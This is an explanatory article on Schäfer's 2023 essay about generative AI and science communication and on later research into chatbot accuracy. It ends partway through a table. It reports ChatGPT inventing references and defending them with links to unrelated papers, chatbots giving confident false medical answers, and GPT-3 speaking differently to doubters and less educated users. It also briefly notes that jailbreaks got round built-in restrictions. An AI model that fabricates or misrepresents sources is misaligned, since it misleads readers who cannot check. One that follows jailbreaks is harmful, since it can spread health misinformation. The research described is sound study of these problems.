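# Mike S. Schäfer's essay "The Notorious GPT" on science communication and generative AI

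## What the essay argued about AI and science communication

Mike S. Schäfer is a professor of science communication at the University of Zurich. In May 2023 the Journal of Science Communication (JCOM) published his essay *The Notorious GPT*, about how ChatGPT and similar systems might change the way science reaches the public. Schäfer (2023) set out what optimists and pessimists were saying about the tools, added some judgements of his own, and called on researchers to study the subject along four lines.

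Science communication here means public communication from and about science that reaches non-experts, such as a newspaper report on a vaccine trial, a university press release or a scientist's public talk. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a user's request. The best-known example in 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, runs on a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and its settings shift slightly towards the right prediction each time. OpenAI then used people's ratings of answers to make the chatbot better at following instructions. Training on next-word prediction rewards likely text whether or not it is true, and much of the argument over ChatGPT and science stems from this.

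### The moment of writing

Schäfer submitted the essay to JCOM on 5 April 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public and three weeks after it released GPT-4, a stronger model. The journal accepted the essay within two weeks. ChatGPT had reached about 100 million users by January, but hardly anyone had had time to study how people used it.

There had also been a recent failure, Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, presented it as an answer to information overload. Nobody can read all the papers in a field, and search engines only point to documents, but a model trained on the literature might write the review, encyclopedia article or lecture notes itself. Galactica's training text came mostly (83%) from 48 million papers. The team selected its material for quality, whereas other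 developers used large parts of the open web. They called language models "a new interface for science" but acknowledged that a model which stores knowledge in its weights may blend pieces of information together, a fault known as hallucination.

Meta took down the public demo of Galactica on 17 November, after three days. That month, the researchers Snoswell and Burgess reported in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that its explanations sounded authoritative but were often subtly wrong. When they tried it on their own fields, it produced the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. They objected that if only an expert can tell whether an explanation is right, the tool is useless for explaining things to anyone else. This objection applies to other AI tools as well.

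Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, gave a milder account a year later in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. Pineau said that people had judged a research project as if it were a product, and that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. If that is so, the episode reflects worse on ChatGPT, which came out two weeks after Galactica with the same weakness and a far larger audience.

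### The opportunities, and the hope for dialogue

Several of the opportunities in Schäfer's essay depend on a language model's ability to rewrite a text for a different kind of reader, which he calls translational. A model could turn a journal article into a 200-word summary that a newspaper reader could follow, or give a press officer a media release, a headline, a series of social media posts or a draft Wikipedia entry. The expected benefit was saving time, because communicators would start from a draft. The Australian magazine *Cosmos* later tried something similar, using GPT-4 to write explainers on subjects such as black holes. *So you wanna be a science communicator* (2024) reports that the magazine checked the explainers against its archive of 15,000 articles, but at least one still contained errors, and staff complained that nobody had consulted them.

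ChatGPT produced only text in early 2023. Schäfer expected that to change soon, and he noted that skilled users were already combining tools so that a chatbot's script could become an infographic, a spoken narration or a video. One user was coding a browser game with GPT-4's help. If people without much programming skill could do the same, a museum educator might build a game around a single exhibit without a budget or a developer.

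Schäfer's strongest hope is that generative AI could make science communication more dialogical, meaning that members of the public can ask questions, answer back and follow up instead of only receiving information. Many in the field prefer this to one-way explanation, but it has been hard to provide. A scientist at a public event can take perhaps twenty questions, and most of the people who come already like science. A chatbot answers at once, at whatever level the user asks for, as many times as the user wants.

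A reader who sees a headline about warming and the Great Barrier Reef might ask a chatbot what the researchers found. The study behind the headline is "Global warming transforms coral reef assemblages", which Hughes and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. If the reply uses the word "assemblage", the reader can ask for an explanation a twelve-year-old would understand, and learn that it means the mix of species living together in one place. The reader might then ask why the mix would change if heat is bad for all corals, and learn that some kinds tolerate it better than others. Later questions might be about an example, whether the old mix could come back, and where the information comes from. A press release wouldn't answer those questions in that order, and few people would ask a marine biologist for the twelve-year-old's version in front of an audience. The exchange takes a few minutes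 and needs no scientist present, so a very large number of people can have one at the same time, each asking about what they don't understand.

This is what the essay means by "at scale". Schäfer writes of a "tantalising potential for broadening, even democratising dialogical science communication", but he says only that AI can provide such dialogue "in principle". The qualification is needed because a chatbot makes it easier to ask questions, but people who stayed away from public lectures may still not be interested enough to ask about coral reefs at home. The coral example also depends on the chatbot being accurate. A chatbot of early 2023, asked for a source, might have cited the paper by Hughes and colleagues or one that does not exist, and a reader who needed "assemblage" explained would be unlikely to notice if the explanation of heat tolerance was wrong.

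### The risks

The first worry after ChatGPT's launch was accuracy, which Schäfer discusses largely by quoting others. Critics called the chatbot a "stochastic parrot" because it strings likely phrases together without understanding them. This is a serious problem for numbers and references. ChatGPT can get a sentence about corals roughly right, but a reference with an invented title leads to no real source. *ChatGPT and the rise of large language models* (De Angelis, Baglivo and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a reference that ChatGPT made up in its first weeks, to a 2020 article by Li and Kim in *PLOS ONE* on the threat of fake academic papers generated by AI, complete with volume and article number. Such references are hard to spot at a glance because they combine real authors' names, real journals and plausible titles.

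Schäfer argues that the problem of inaccuracy was already shrinking. He cites the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and tools such as Perplexity, which tried to ground answers more firmly in evidence by combining a language model with a search of the scholarly literature. He still tells practitioners to remain wary. De Angelis and colleagues cite exam results that support his claim of improvement. ChatGPT scored around 50 to 60% on the US medical licensing examination, close to the pass mark, and GPT-4 beat the pass mark by more than 20 points. They also warn that passing an exam is far from being useful in a clinic, and the same presumably applies to explaining a study to a lay reader. In August 2025, OpenAI was still announcing fewer hallucinations, this time with GPT-5, but performance remained uneven across tasks, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*.

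Greater accuracy does not fully answer Snoswell and Burgess's objection, either. If wrong answers fell from one in five to one in fifty, lay readers would be much better off on average, but they still could not tell which answers were wrong and would have less reason to check.

Training data causes other problems. ChatGPT's training data ended in 2021, so a question about a newer study could get an outdated answer or a guess. The essay mentions bias several times, but only in general terms. Schäfer was more specific in a July 2023 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, a service of the European Parliament. He said the answers probably overrepresent some topics, views and regions of the world, and that outsiders struggle to establish how far because the companies have not disclosed their training data. Cleaner data would help only to a limited extent. Galactica was trained mostly on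 papers, and published papers, as Snoswell and Burgess point out, already lean towards positive results and certainty, so a model that imitates them also picks up their confident tone.

Schäfer also discusses the volume of AI-generated text, which affects more people than a single wrong answer because it changes what everyone finds when they look for information. His memorable phrases for this are all borrowed, including "AI-driven infodemic," which comes from De Angelis and colleagues. An infodemic is a flood of information, much of it false, that spreads rapidly around a health emergency such as COVID-19. De Angelis and colleagues argue that language models let anyone, whatever their knowledge or intentions, produce growing amounts of health-related text and aim it at chosen groups. They say that they are speculating.

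Schäfer takes the idea of a polluted pool of knowledge from *Artificial Intelligence*, a post of 6 January 2023 on the blog Making Science Public by Brigitte Nerlich, who studies science, language and society at the University of Nottingham. Nerlich describes a loop in which ChatGPT draws on existing knowledge and adds its output, some of it wrong, to the pool that later answers draw on. Schäfer prints "pollution of our knowledge pool" as a quotation, though Nerlich wrote that the pool "may gradually get polluted and diluted". He also leaves out her remark that popular science and history books have muddled established facts for years without AI.

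The phrase "wrongness at scale" comes from Eric Ulken, then a product director at the American newspaper publisher Gannett. He used it in *Generative AI brings wrongness at scale*, one of many predictions for journalism in 2023 that Nieman Lab published in December 2022. It refers to errors produced quickly, in large numbers and with apparent certainty by a system that obscures its sources. Ulken was thinking of, among others, people who game search rankings and would publish thousands of respectable-looking articles that no human had checked. He also wrote that the tools will "undoubtedly" get better, and recommended them for narrow jobs under human supervision.

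Deliberate misuse adds to the misinformation that generative AI can produce without anyone intending to deceive. OpenAI had built restrictions into ChatGPT, but users soon found wordings, known as jailbreaks, that got round them. Someone could then generate a false story about a vaccine in fluent scientific prose, with one version for young parents and another for pensioners. De Angelis and colleagues add that detection was falling behind. The usual detectors had trouble with ChatGPT's text, and their replacements did poorly on GPT-4's. They wanted regulators to permit the release of new models only if their output was detectable. Schäfer himself added that hostility to science, a subject on which he had published, had become more prominent, and he thought that a convergence of fabricated and diluted knowledge would do particular harm in such a climate.

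On the risk to jobs, Schäfer cites a 2023 preprint in which Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could speed up about 15% of US workers' tasks without loss of quality, and between 47 and 56% once companies had built further software on top of them. These figures cover the whole economy and count tasks rather than jobs. A press officer who drafts faster may well keep the job and write more releases. Schäfer connected the figures with science communication, where universities in some countries were short of money and science journalism was in economic crisis in many, giving employers a motive to cut salary costs when AI saves time. He says only that this "could result in considerable challenges" for practitioners.

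### What the claims rest on

Schäfer reports no tests of these claims. He counted publications to show how little his field had written about AI, and otherwise relied on what others had said by spring 2023. He cites only slight support for several of his main points.

| Claim in the essay | Support cited |
|---|---|
| Chatbots can streamline the search for content ideas | A LinkedIn post |
| They explain complicated issues simply | A web article from a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities |
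| They can summarise research | A medical preprint entitled "Learning to fake it" |
| They respond immediately to specific questions | A software vendor's website |
| Users can repeat questions, even "dumb" ones | The preprint by De Angelis and colleagues |
| They can help to produce games | A tweet |
| Newer systems already do what people thought AI would be bad at | A tweet |
| Users will bypass the built-in restrictions | A how-to article on Medium |

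Schäfer's source on summarising is an odd choice, because the preprint's full title includes "limited responses and fabricated references", and he cites it again two pages later for the poor quality of ChatGPT's replies. The source on repeated questions matters more, because the hope for dialogue depends on it. The published version of the article by De Angelis and colleagues covers misinformation and help for researchers but doesn't mention lay people asking the same thing twice, though its preprint may have. If it didn't, the case for dialogue rests on the vendor's page and on a magazine's conversation with ChatGPT that names the chatbot as a co-author.

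Schäfer also quotes ChatGPT's response when he asked it, on 26 February 2023, how it could affect science communication. ChatGPT answered that it would provide "a reliable and accessible source of information" that would build trust in science. The answer demonstrates fluency well, but it isn't evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because a language model will write a hopeful paragraph about most products on request, and ChatGPT's reliability was the point in dispute.

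The essay is best read as a synthesis of early opinion, written when better evidence barely existed. JCOM's *ChatGPT & Scicomm* (2023) announced it in measured terms, as a critical reflection and a call to action. Schäfer's own claims are fairly modest: AI will matter a great deal to science communication, its practical potential is already considerable, dialogue at scale is possible in principle, and accuracy is improving but needs watching. He does not predict an infodemic, and he leaves it to researchers to find out whether AI "really" produces wrongness at scale.

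Schäfer barely discusses trust. In the body of the essay, the word appears only in ChatGPT's description of itself. He cites Haven (2022), *ChatGPT and the future of trust*, on reliable content drowning in mediocre text, which is hardly Haven's subject. Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, predicted that people would deliberately use such tools to undermine trust in the information around them, driving others out of public debate and into communities of the like-minded. The omission weakens Schäfer's argument about dialogue, because a correct answer about the reef doesn't help a reader who disbelieves all chatbots, and a wrong one does more damage if the reader believes them all.

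The essay does not call AI an "intermediary", meaning a person, organisation or system that selects and passes on information between its source and the public. That term comes from later work such as Greussing and colleagues (2025), who compare ChatGPT in that role with Google Search in *The perception and use of generative AI for science-related information search*. They cite Schäfer for the idea that plain language and unlimited questions can make a chatbot a valuable source for users.

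In the July interview with the European Science-Media Hub, Schäfer was more emphatic about AI's importance, calling it a "gamechanger", and more explicit about what was still unknown. He said it was hard to tell how ChatGPT would affect the way people take in scientific knowledge. He thought researchers urgently needed to find out whether people trust it, how it affects their knowledge, and even whether it changes their idea of what knowledge is. He expected the answers to differ between groups of the public.

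Schäfer had warned in the essay that practised users would get more out of the technology than others, and in the interview he called the skill "prompting literacy", the ability to phrase a request so that it gets a useful answer. The reader of the reef story had some of this skill, and knew to ask for simpler words, an example and the source. Someone who stops at the first reply gets a short article of uncertain quality. Schäfer advised people to build the skill by playing around with the tools, and to check the tools' factual claims carefully.

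## The research programme it proposed and how far researchers followed it

### The gap in early 2023

Schäfer called for research on these hopes and fears because there was so little of it. In February 2023 he searched Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, for work with both "science communication" and "artificial intelligence" in its title, keywords or abstract. He found only a handful of publications, nearly all from the previous few years, although he had not limited the search to generative AI. He also found little in the field's three most influential journals, JCOM, *Public Understanding of Science* and *Science Communication*.

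This kind of search misses some relevant studies. It finds a study of "automated journalism" or "chatbots" only if the title, keywords or abstract also contain both of Schäfer's phrases, and a psychologist or computer scientist has little reason to write "science communication". Still, Schäfer noticed the same shortage when he gathered material for the essay. Many people were writing about how ChatGPT would affect other fields, including scholarly publishing, but few were writing about how it would affect science communication.

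### The four avenues

Schäfer proposed four avenues of research. The first, communication about AI, treats AI as a topic like any other in science. Researchers would study how companies, universities, regulators and campaigners talk about generative AI, how newspapers, social media and fiction portray it, and where non-experts get their information about it. Some of this research existed, but it tended to focus on companies in English-speaking countries and rarely covered generative AI. When the European Science-Media Hub interviewed Schäfer that July, he was doing related research on how people in public debates in China, the US and Germany imagine AI's development and its impact on society.

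Schäfer's second avenue for research was communication with AI, since people can converse with chatbots. His example was a 2022 preprint by Chen and colleagues, who analysed about 20,000 dialogues between GPT-3 and 3,290 people on climate change and Black Lives Matter. GPT-3 gave climate change deniers more research results and links than it gave other people, but used more negative language with them.

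Companies' secrecy about their models makes it hard for researchers to explain why a chatbot's answers differ. Schäfer suggested reverse engineering, which means varying the inputs to a closed system and comparing the outputs. A researcher might ask ChatGPT about vaccine safety a hundred times as a nurse and a hundred times as a worried parent, then compare the evidence and tone of the answers. Any consistent difference would be a real finding about the chatbot, but its cause would remain unclear. It could lie in the training text, in people's ratings of earlier answers or in instructions the company adds behind the scenes, and the next update might remove the difference. Schäfer acknowledged that the method is limited and recommended it for lack of a better one.

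The third avenue concerns the science communication ecosystem, meaning the communicators, channels, platforms and audiences involved in bringing science to the public. Here Schäfer turned the claims about dialogue, accuracy and wrongness at scale that he had reported earlier in the essay into research questions. He also asked whether some fields suit chatbots better than others. Climate science might, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change regularly publishes clear summaries of the evidence that a model can be trained on, while a small or very new field has nothing comparable.

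Two of Schäfer's questions about the ecosystem concern inequality. The first is about power between communicators. Generative AI might narrow the gap between small and large organisations, because a patients' charity with one part-time press officer can now produce as many texts as a much larger organisation used to. It might also widen the gap, because a drug company can use the same tools with more staff and money. Schäfer did not say which he expected. The second question is about digital divides between users. First-level divides are in access, for instance when some people cannot afford the better chatbot, and second-level divides are in the skill to use it well. He thought generative AI would probably produce digital divides.

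Schäfer also asked how far AI would assist science communicators and how far it would replace them. The magazine *Cosmos*, which used GPT-4 to write explainers, shows why the two are hard to separate. According to Physics World, it ran the experiment a few months after making five of its eight staff redundant.

The fourth avenue is new theory. Communication research developed to study communication between people, and Schäfer's example of a concept that no longer fits is the distinction between misinformation and disinformation, which depends on intent. A journalist who misreads a study and publishes a false figure spreads misinformation, while a lobbyist who publishes the same figure knowing it is false spreads disinformation. When a chatbot invents the figure, it is hard to say that it either made an honest mistake or meant to deceive anyone. The intentions of the people around it don't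 settle which term applies either, since the user may have asked in good faith, and the company knew that its product would make some things up but not that it would invent this figure. Schäfer did not propose a replacement but pointed to fields that already study people and machines together, such as human-machine communication and science and technology studies.

### Who shapes the technology

Schäfer closed the essay by arguing that society can influence how technology develops. He drew on the Social Construction of Technology, a school of research which holds that a technology's development depends on social, cultural and political factors as well as on what the technology can do. He thought science communication researchers could contribute, for example by helping to identify and change the values and biases built into AI systems.

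His other examples were only days old when he submitted the essay. In March 2023 an open letter called for a voluntary moratorium on AI development, and at the end of that month Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The moratorium never happened, but OpenAI added privacy information and controls and restored ChatGPT in Italy within about a month. A regulator with legal powers had changed the product slightly, which supports a modest version of Schäfer's claim.

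Schäfer also worried that a few Western corporations were quickly gaining control of a core technology, as they had with search engines and social media. Chinese developers have since released strong open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that American companies such as Airbnb have adopted Chinese models.

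The essay does not discuss AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want) or the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fear of losing control of AI was part of the case for the moratorium, but Schäfer mentions the moratorium only as an example of public debate about rules for AI.

### What the field then published

In June 2024 Schäfer and three colleagues at the University of Zurich, Sabrina Kessler, Daniela Mahl and Sophia Volk, hosted one of the first research conferences on the subject. The conference, the annual meeting of the German Communication Association's science communication division, drew 49 submissions and 34 presentations, with 98 authors from seven countries. The University of Zurich's *Science Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 82 researchers and 43 practitioners attended. Speakers presented early findings on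 how German universities and science journalists were using AI, and panellists worried that research would struggle to keep up with the technology.

The four organisers then invited 14 of the contributors to submit full papers for a JCOM special issue, *Science Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which contains ten research articles and ends with a review by the organisers. They repeated Schäfer's Scopus search in January 2025 and found that the number of publications was rising from a very low base. They also examined the three leading journals closely and found 35 studies in which both AI and science communication were central. Only two dated from before 2020, and more than 40% came out in 2024. About 17% dealt specifically with generative AI.

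The reviewers sorted the 35 studies by Schäfer's avenues, and the editors sorted the special issue in the same way.

| Avenue | Share of the 35 studies up to 2024 | Research articles in the special issue |
|---|---|---|
| Communication about AI | 71% | 3 |
| Communication with AI | 14% | 5 |
| Effects on the ecosystem | 14% | 1 |
| Theory and, from 2025, methods | None on methods | 1 |

Communication about AI is by far the most studied topic in the review, probably because it is the easiest to study. Newspaper articles and social media posts about AI are public and remain available, and researchers can analyse them as they did coverage of earlier technologies. Conversations with chatbots are private, so researchers have to collect them first. But the 71% figure doesn't show how researchers responded to Schäfer's call, because the 35 studies include work from before the essay and before ChatGPT.

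The special issue's apparent shift towards communication with AI comes partly from a broader definition. In 2023 this avenue covered how generative AI works and people's exchanges with it, while the question of how widely communicators would use AI belonged to research on the ecosystem. By 2025 the reviewers also counted communicators' and journalists' use of AI as communication with AI, which is why the category's five articles include two on university press offices and science newsrooms. The other three are a survey of people who look up scientific information with ChatGPT and two studies of how people judge AI-written arguments and AI avatars. None of the five examines actual conversations between members of the public and a chatbot, as Chen and colleagues had done. The only article on the ecosystem is an ethnography of how YouTube's recommendation algorithms influence science videos,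 and it is not about generative AI.

The reviewers also extended the fourth avenue, which in 2023 covered only theory, to include AI's impact on research methods. Researchers might use a language model to review literature, suggest hypotheses or sort thousands of news articles into categories, and one article in the special issue tests ChatGPT on a classification task. The addition is sensible, but it shifts some attention from the public to researchers. About a quarter of the 35 studies were theoretical, but the reviewers assigned every study to one of the other three avenues, so their figures do not show how many tried to build the theory Schäfer had asked for.

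The review's percentages are best taken as approximate. Three of the studies it gives as examples from its sample appeared outside the three journals it covered, including the dialogue study by Chen and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. The review also reports that four studies combined qualitative and quantitative methods but, a few lines later, that nearly 30% used mixed methods. The restriction to three journals probably matters more, because a psychologist who tests people's reactions to a chatbot, or a doctor who checks its medical answers, will usually publish elsewhere. The review may therefore understate how much researchers know about communication with AI, even if it describes these three journals fairly.

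### Attempts at theory

The most developed response to Schäfer's call for theory is a framework that Inbal Klein-Avraham and colleagues, a team from Israel and Germany, published in JCOM in 2024. It is meant to help researchers and educators who are not AI experts describe or compare tools such as ChatGPT, Google Search and Wikipedia. Users of the framework first consider the context, because a tool that suits a young adult deciding whether to eat only fruit may not suit a Zulu-speaking fourth-grader writing about energy sources. They then examine the tool through three "lenses".

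- Technological properties: what the tool was built to do, what information it relies on, and how accurate and relevant its output is.
- User experience: how interactive and open about its workings the tool is, how much control it gives the user, and how much effort it takes compared with what it offers.
- Content presentation: whether the answer names and links its sources, gives evidence, deals with rival claims and makes clear what most scientists think.

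A comparison of the effort that search engines and chatbots require illustrates the framework. Someone who uses a conventional search engine has to phrase a query, judge the results, choose some, read them and put the information together. Someone who uses Google's chatbot Gemini only has to phrase a question. The chatbot clearly takes less effort, but the steps it saves include comparing sources. A researcher who applied only the second lens might rate the chatbot highly and miss what they would have found with the third.

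Researchers can examine everything on the list from outside, which helps with closed systems. The framework also adjusts an old model of communication, in which a communicator sends a message through a channel to a receiver. Klein-Avraham and colleagues merge the communicator and the channel because a chatbot acts as both. They say the result may not be a coherent theory, and it gets no further than Schäfer did on the problem of intent.

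Others have worked on narrower problems. Anqi Shao's *Beyond misinformation* (2025) offers a framework for studying AI hallucinations in science communication, a problem close to Schäfer's example. *Quality in science communication with communicative artificial intelligence*, by Silva Luna, Broer and colleagues (2025), sets out principles for judging the quality of science communication that involves AI. In an editorial for an issue of *Media and Communication*, Greussing, Jonas and colleagues (2026) consider how generative AI redistributes epistemic authority, meaning whom or what people accept as a source of knowledge. All four of the issue's editors had worked on the Klein-Avraham framework.

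Hardly anyone seems to have criticised Schäfer's agenda directly, but Zhang's *Science Popularization Writing in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) conflicts with its premise that AI is an agent in science communication. Zhang describes AI instead as writing infrastructure that depends on human judgement. On that view, researchers would study the writers who use AI, and mainly ask what they check and whether they put their names to the result. This description suits a press officer who drafts a release with ChatGPT and then corrects it. It works less well for a reader who asks a chatbot about the Great Barrier Reef and gets its answer with no writer in between. Schäfer's agenda covers both cases, but it is so broad that it would cover almost any study of AI and science communication.

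### How much of this the essay caused

The field did much of what Schäfer asked for, but ChatGPT is a more obvious cause than his essay. Researchers who study how the public learns about science would have taken an interest in such a popular chatbot anyway. The 2025 review, which Schäfer co-wrote, attributes the surge in publications to ChatGPT and similar tools.

Some of the researchers had also been studying the subject before Schäfer's essay appeared. The essay cites a conference paper by Esther Greussing, Monika Taddicken and Ayelet Baram-Tsabari on how AI that communicates changes people's roles in dealing with knowledge. The paper dates from May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. All three later contributed to the Klein-Avraham framework and drew on Schäfer's work.

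Much of the visible uptake also comes from Schäfer's own group, and that part shows little about whether he persuaded anyone else. He helped to organise the conference, edit the special issue and write the review, which assesses the field using a revised version of his categories. With Mahl and Volk he now leads a project on how generative AI is changing science communication in Switzerland, which runs from 2025 to 2028 with 770,148 francs from the Swiss National Science Foundation. The University of Zurich lists data donations, in which people hand over records of their own digital activity, among the project's methods. If those records include chat logs, the project could supply the evidence on real conversations that the special issue lacks.

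In early 2024 two Nature journals published short articles on generative AI and science communication. One, by Biyela, Schäfer and five others in *Nature Reviews Physics*, deals with the physical sciences. The other, by Alvarez and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, collects the views of six experts, not including Schäfer. These experts evidently shared much the same mixture of hope and worry as Schäfer's group. According to the summary in NTU's *New article in Nature Human Behaviour (with Alvarez et al.)*, the technology could "revolutionize" the way scientists communicate, but there are many reasons for caution. One of the six, Aylin Caliskan, worried that people might treat generative AI as a substitute for real science, as Tech Policy Lab's *Co-director speaks to AI and impact on science communication* (2024) reports.

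Later surveys of the subject do not always use Schäfer's scheme. The journal *Science Communication* published a special issue on AI in June 2026, and its guest editorial, *Science Communication in the Age of AI* (2026), organises the subject around AI's two roles, as a tool for science communication and as a topic of it. One of the articles, *Communicating Science in the Age of GenAI* (2026), explores whether AI feedback can improve people's science writing, a training question that Schäfer had not listed. In Turkey, Karakoç Keskin (2026), in *Bilim İletişimi ve Yapay Zekâ*, reviewed how the literature conceptualises AI and which themes it discusses.

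Researchers elsewhere cite the essay mostly as background. Klein-Avraham and colleagues cite it for the general point that AI is disrupting science communication and needs careful study. A call for papers in the journal *Publications*, *The Impact of AI on Disinformation or Misinformation in Science Communication*, cites its warning that AI can spread errors as well as knowledge. Neither uses the four avenues as a research plan. The special issue and review from Zurich follow the avenues most closely.

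## Tests of AI answers and experiments with readers

Schäfer left it to researchers to find out how accurately AI describes science and how its answers affect readers. Some have since checked the models' answers to questions, while others have recorded volunteers' reactions to AI-written text. Developers have replaced most of the models involved, so their figures mainly apply to the chatbots of 2022 to 2025.

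### Invented references

One of the earliest tests was *Learning to Fake It* (2023), a medical preprint by Gravel, D'Amours-Gravel and Osmanlliu that Schäfer cited as evidence of the poor quality of ChatGPT's replies. In February 2023, they asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 20 medical questions, each based on a study published in a leading medical journal in late 2022. After each answer, they asked for references. They had planned to ask experts how relevant the references were, but they could not find the first six articles, so they checked whether the references existed.

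The researchers checked 59 references and found that 41 (69%) did not exist. All 59 titles seemed relevant to the question, and 56 of the references named a recognised organisation or an author who had published on the subject. The real references often contained errors. Only three of the 42 references to journal articles were correct in every detail. When the researchers challenged two of the references, ChatGPT replied that both were in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and gave links to unrelated papers.

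The answers themselves were better. Researchers from 17 of the original studies marked them on a scale where 50% was the minimum acceptable, and the median mark was 60%. They found errors in 12 of the 17 answers, five of them major. ChatGPT overstated deaths from *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, by a factor of ten, and it described an oral steroid as an injection. The markers were demanding because each had just published on the question, and they had no human-written answers for comparison. The questions were also hard for a model whose training data ended in 2021, before the studies came out.

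*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* compares six early tests, including the one by Gravel and colleagues, and reports that 51% of their 732 citations were invented. The share ranged from 17% in a medical test to 94% in a geography test with only 18 citations.

A more recent test, reported in *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), suggests a large improvement. Researchers put 93 questions about stem cells to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok 3. All three invented references, but ChatGPT invented only five, compared with 41 in 20 answers in early 2023. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions. Four of ChatGPT's five invented references were just titles, with no journal or year, which might make a reader suspicious. Grok 3 invented 15 articles, 11 of them with an author, a journal and a year. Schäfer's view that the problem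 was shrinking holds up fairly well for ChatGPT's references, but not necessarily for every chatbot's.

### What ChatGPT told different audiences

How often a chatbot makes mistakes also depends on what people ask it. For *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science* (2024), Volk, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed ChatGPT 40 times in October 2023, using GPT-3.5 for half of the interviews and GPT-4 for the other half. Schäfer's essay had recommended this kind of reverse engineering. They set up five accounts, left one user profile blank and wrote the other four to match audience groups from Swiss surveys. These ranged from "Sciencephiles", who trust science highly, to the "Disengaged", who have little interest or trust in it. They asked the same 29 questions from every account, such as whether astrology is reliable and what to think of scientists who plagiarise.

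Every account got essentially the scientific consensus on climate change, COVID-19 vaccination, astrology and homeopathy, and only the presentation differed. GPT-4 told a Sciencephile that someone with such strong trust in science would probably agree that homeopathy doesn't work, while the Disengaged got a softer introduction. So ChatGPT did not tell doubters what they might have liked to hear, but the test was mild because even the Disengaged profile expressed moderate support for science, and no profile described a person convinced that vaccines are dangerous.

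Only four of the 664 references in these interviews (0.6%) did not exist, although 27% had broken links. Volk and colleagues suggest that the figure was low because they asked for references on broad subjects such as genetically modified food, about which well-known institutions have published a great deal, whereas Gravel and colleagues asked about specialised research. A reader who asked about a settled subject was therefore much less likely to get an invented reference than one who asked about a recent study, and a lot of science news is about recent studies.

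The answers were less balanced about what science is. Of ChatGPT's 1,524 mentions of particular disciplines, 65% were of natural sciences (here including medicine), 27% of social sciences and 7% of the humanities. Some of this imbalance arises because the interviews were in English, in which "science" usually excludes history and literature, while the German *Wissenschaft* includes them. Language less easily explains why ChatGPT described research mostly as experiment and measurement, and rarely mentioned fieldwork or other qualitative methods until the researchers pointed out the omission.

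Two of the results give reason to doubt that chatbots will make science communication more of a dialogue. ChatGPT mostly described science communication as experts passing information to a passive public. Its answers were also hard to read. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, they averaged about 20, which counts as "very difficult". The Disengaged, whose profile described them as knowing little about how science works, got answers that scored 21, against 20 for the Sciencephiles. ChatGPT could probably have written more simply if asked, but the profile alone did not lead it to do so.

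### Overgeneralised summaries and false premises

A summary can mislead readers without inventing facts, for example by stating that a drug lowers blood pressure when the trial found this only in 200 middle-aged patients. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested for such overgeneralisation in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

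Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this test, so the improvement in references does not extend to every kind of error. Schäfer considered summarising one of the most promising uses of generative AI. A press officer who checks a draft for wrong numbers could easily miss a change from "lowered" to "lowers".

Chatbots can also give wrong answers because the user's question contains an error. In August 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, reported that a single made-up term in a medical question could lead ChatGPT or DeepSeek R1 to produce convincing but false information about it, according to MedCity News' *Popular AI Chatbots Are Spreading False Medical Info, Mount Sinai Researchers Say* (2025). Girish Nadkarni, Mount Sinai's chief AI officer, called the typical result a "confident yet entirely wrong answer", as HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled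 by fake medical info* (2025) reports. The researchers planted the false terms on purpose, so their test establishes that the weakness exists but not how often it affects real users. But lay people do misremember the names of diseases and drugs, and a good doctor or science journalist would ask what they meant.

All of these tests measure answers to prompts that researchers chose. Gravel and colleagues found that 69% of references were invented, while Volk and colleagues found 0.6%. Both figures can be right, because each applies only to the questions and models tested, in the month of the test. Neither is an error rate for everyday use. Estimating that would require experts to check the answers in a representative sample of real conversations about science, and a way to find out which errors the users believed.

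### Unequal treatment

As an example of communication with AI, Schäfer had used a study in which real people talked to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor. For this study, *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2024) recruited people through Amazon's crowdworking platform between December 2021 and February 2022. Each person chatted with GPT-3 about either climate change or Black Lives Matter for six to twelve rounds, and filled in a survey before and after. After exclusions, 3,290 people remained. The 20,000 dialogues mentioned in the abstract are rounds of conversation, of which there were 26,211, or about eight per person.

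Chen and colleagues found that users' experience differed by opinion and education, but not significantly by race or gender. People who doubted climate change rated the chatbot 0.32 points lower than others did on a five-point scale, and their willingness to recommend it was 0.69 points lower. People without a bachelor's degree also had a worse experience. Yet during the chat, the doubters' views moved 0.2 points further towards the scientific position than other people's did.

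GPT-3's replies also differed between groups. On climate change, besides the extra links for doubters, it gave people without a degree more scientific justification. On Black Lives Matter, it was more likely to answer both unsupportive and less educated users by simply stating a preference, such as not wanting to discuss the matter. The abstract describes its language towards both groups as more negative in general. In the detailed results, GPT-3 used more negative wording with people who held minority opinions in the Black Lives Matter conversations, and fewer positive words with less educated people in the climate conversations.

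Schäfer cited an earlier version of this study, the September 2022 manuscript *A critical appraisal of equity in conversational AI* by Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022). The participants and main findings are the same in the published article, but some of the findings are worded and analysed differently.

| | Manuscript, 2022 | Published article, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
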